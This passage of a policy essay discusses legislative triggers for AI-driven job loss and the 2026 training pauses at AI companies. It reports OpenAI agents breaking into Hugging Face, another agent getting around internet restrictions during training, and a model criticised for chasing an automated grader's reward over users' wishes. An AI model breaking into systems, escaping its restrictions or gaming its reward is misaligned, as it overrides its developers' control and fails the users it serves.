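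Legislators can reduce the delay by deciding in advance what should happen. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs in a recession without a new vote in parliament, and a law could similarly require payments if wages fell below a certain share of national income. Such triggers have to measure the right thing. The bill in the US House covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

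### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

Slowing AI down would also give institutions time, and AI companies halted some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

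These decisions show that a company can stop quickly when it has lost control of its own systems, even while racing competitors. They did not slow the field much. If horizons double every 131 days, a complete two-week halt leaves them about 7% shorter than they would have been, and none of these pauses stopped all the companies at once. Freezing capabilities for one five-year parliament would mean forgoing about 14 doublings at that rate.

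The delay before GPT-6.2 Astra may not have solved the problem that made OpenAI shelve its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called the public version "pretty misaligned" because it often pursued whatever an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. That is one person's judgement, but OpenAI also acknowledged that the model needed work to make it easier to use.

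The pauses changed how OpenAI used its staff. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the increase sped up after the Hugging Face incident. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents also rose by 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices, although the September figure may have been low because of the pause. OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, and it did not need a regulator's approval to do so.
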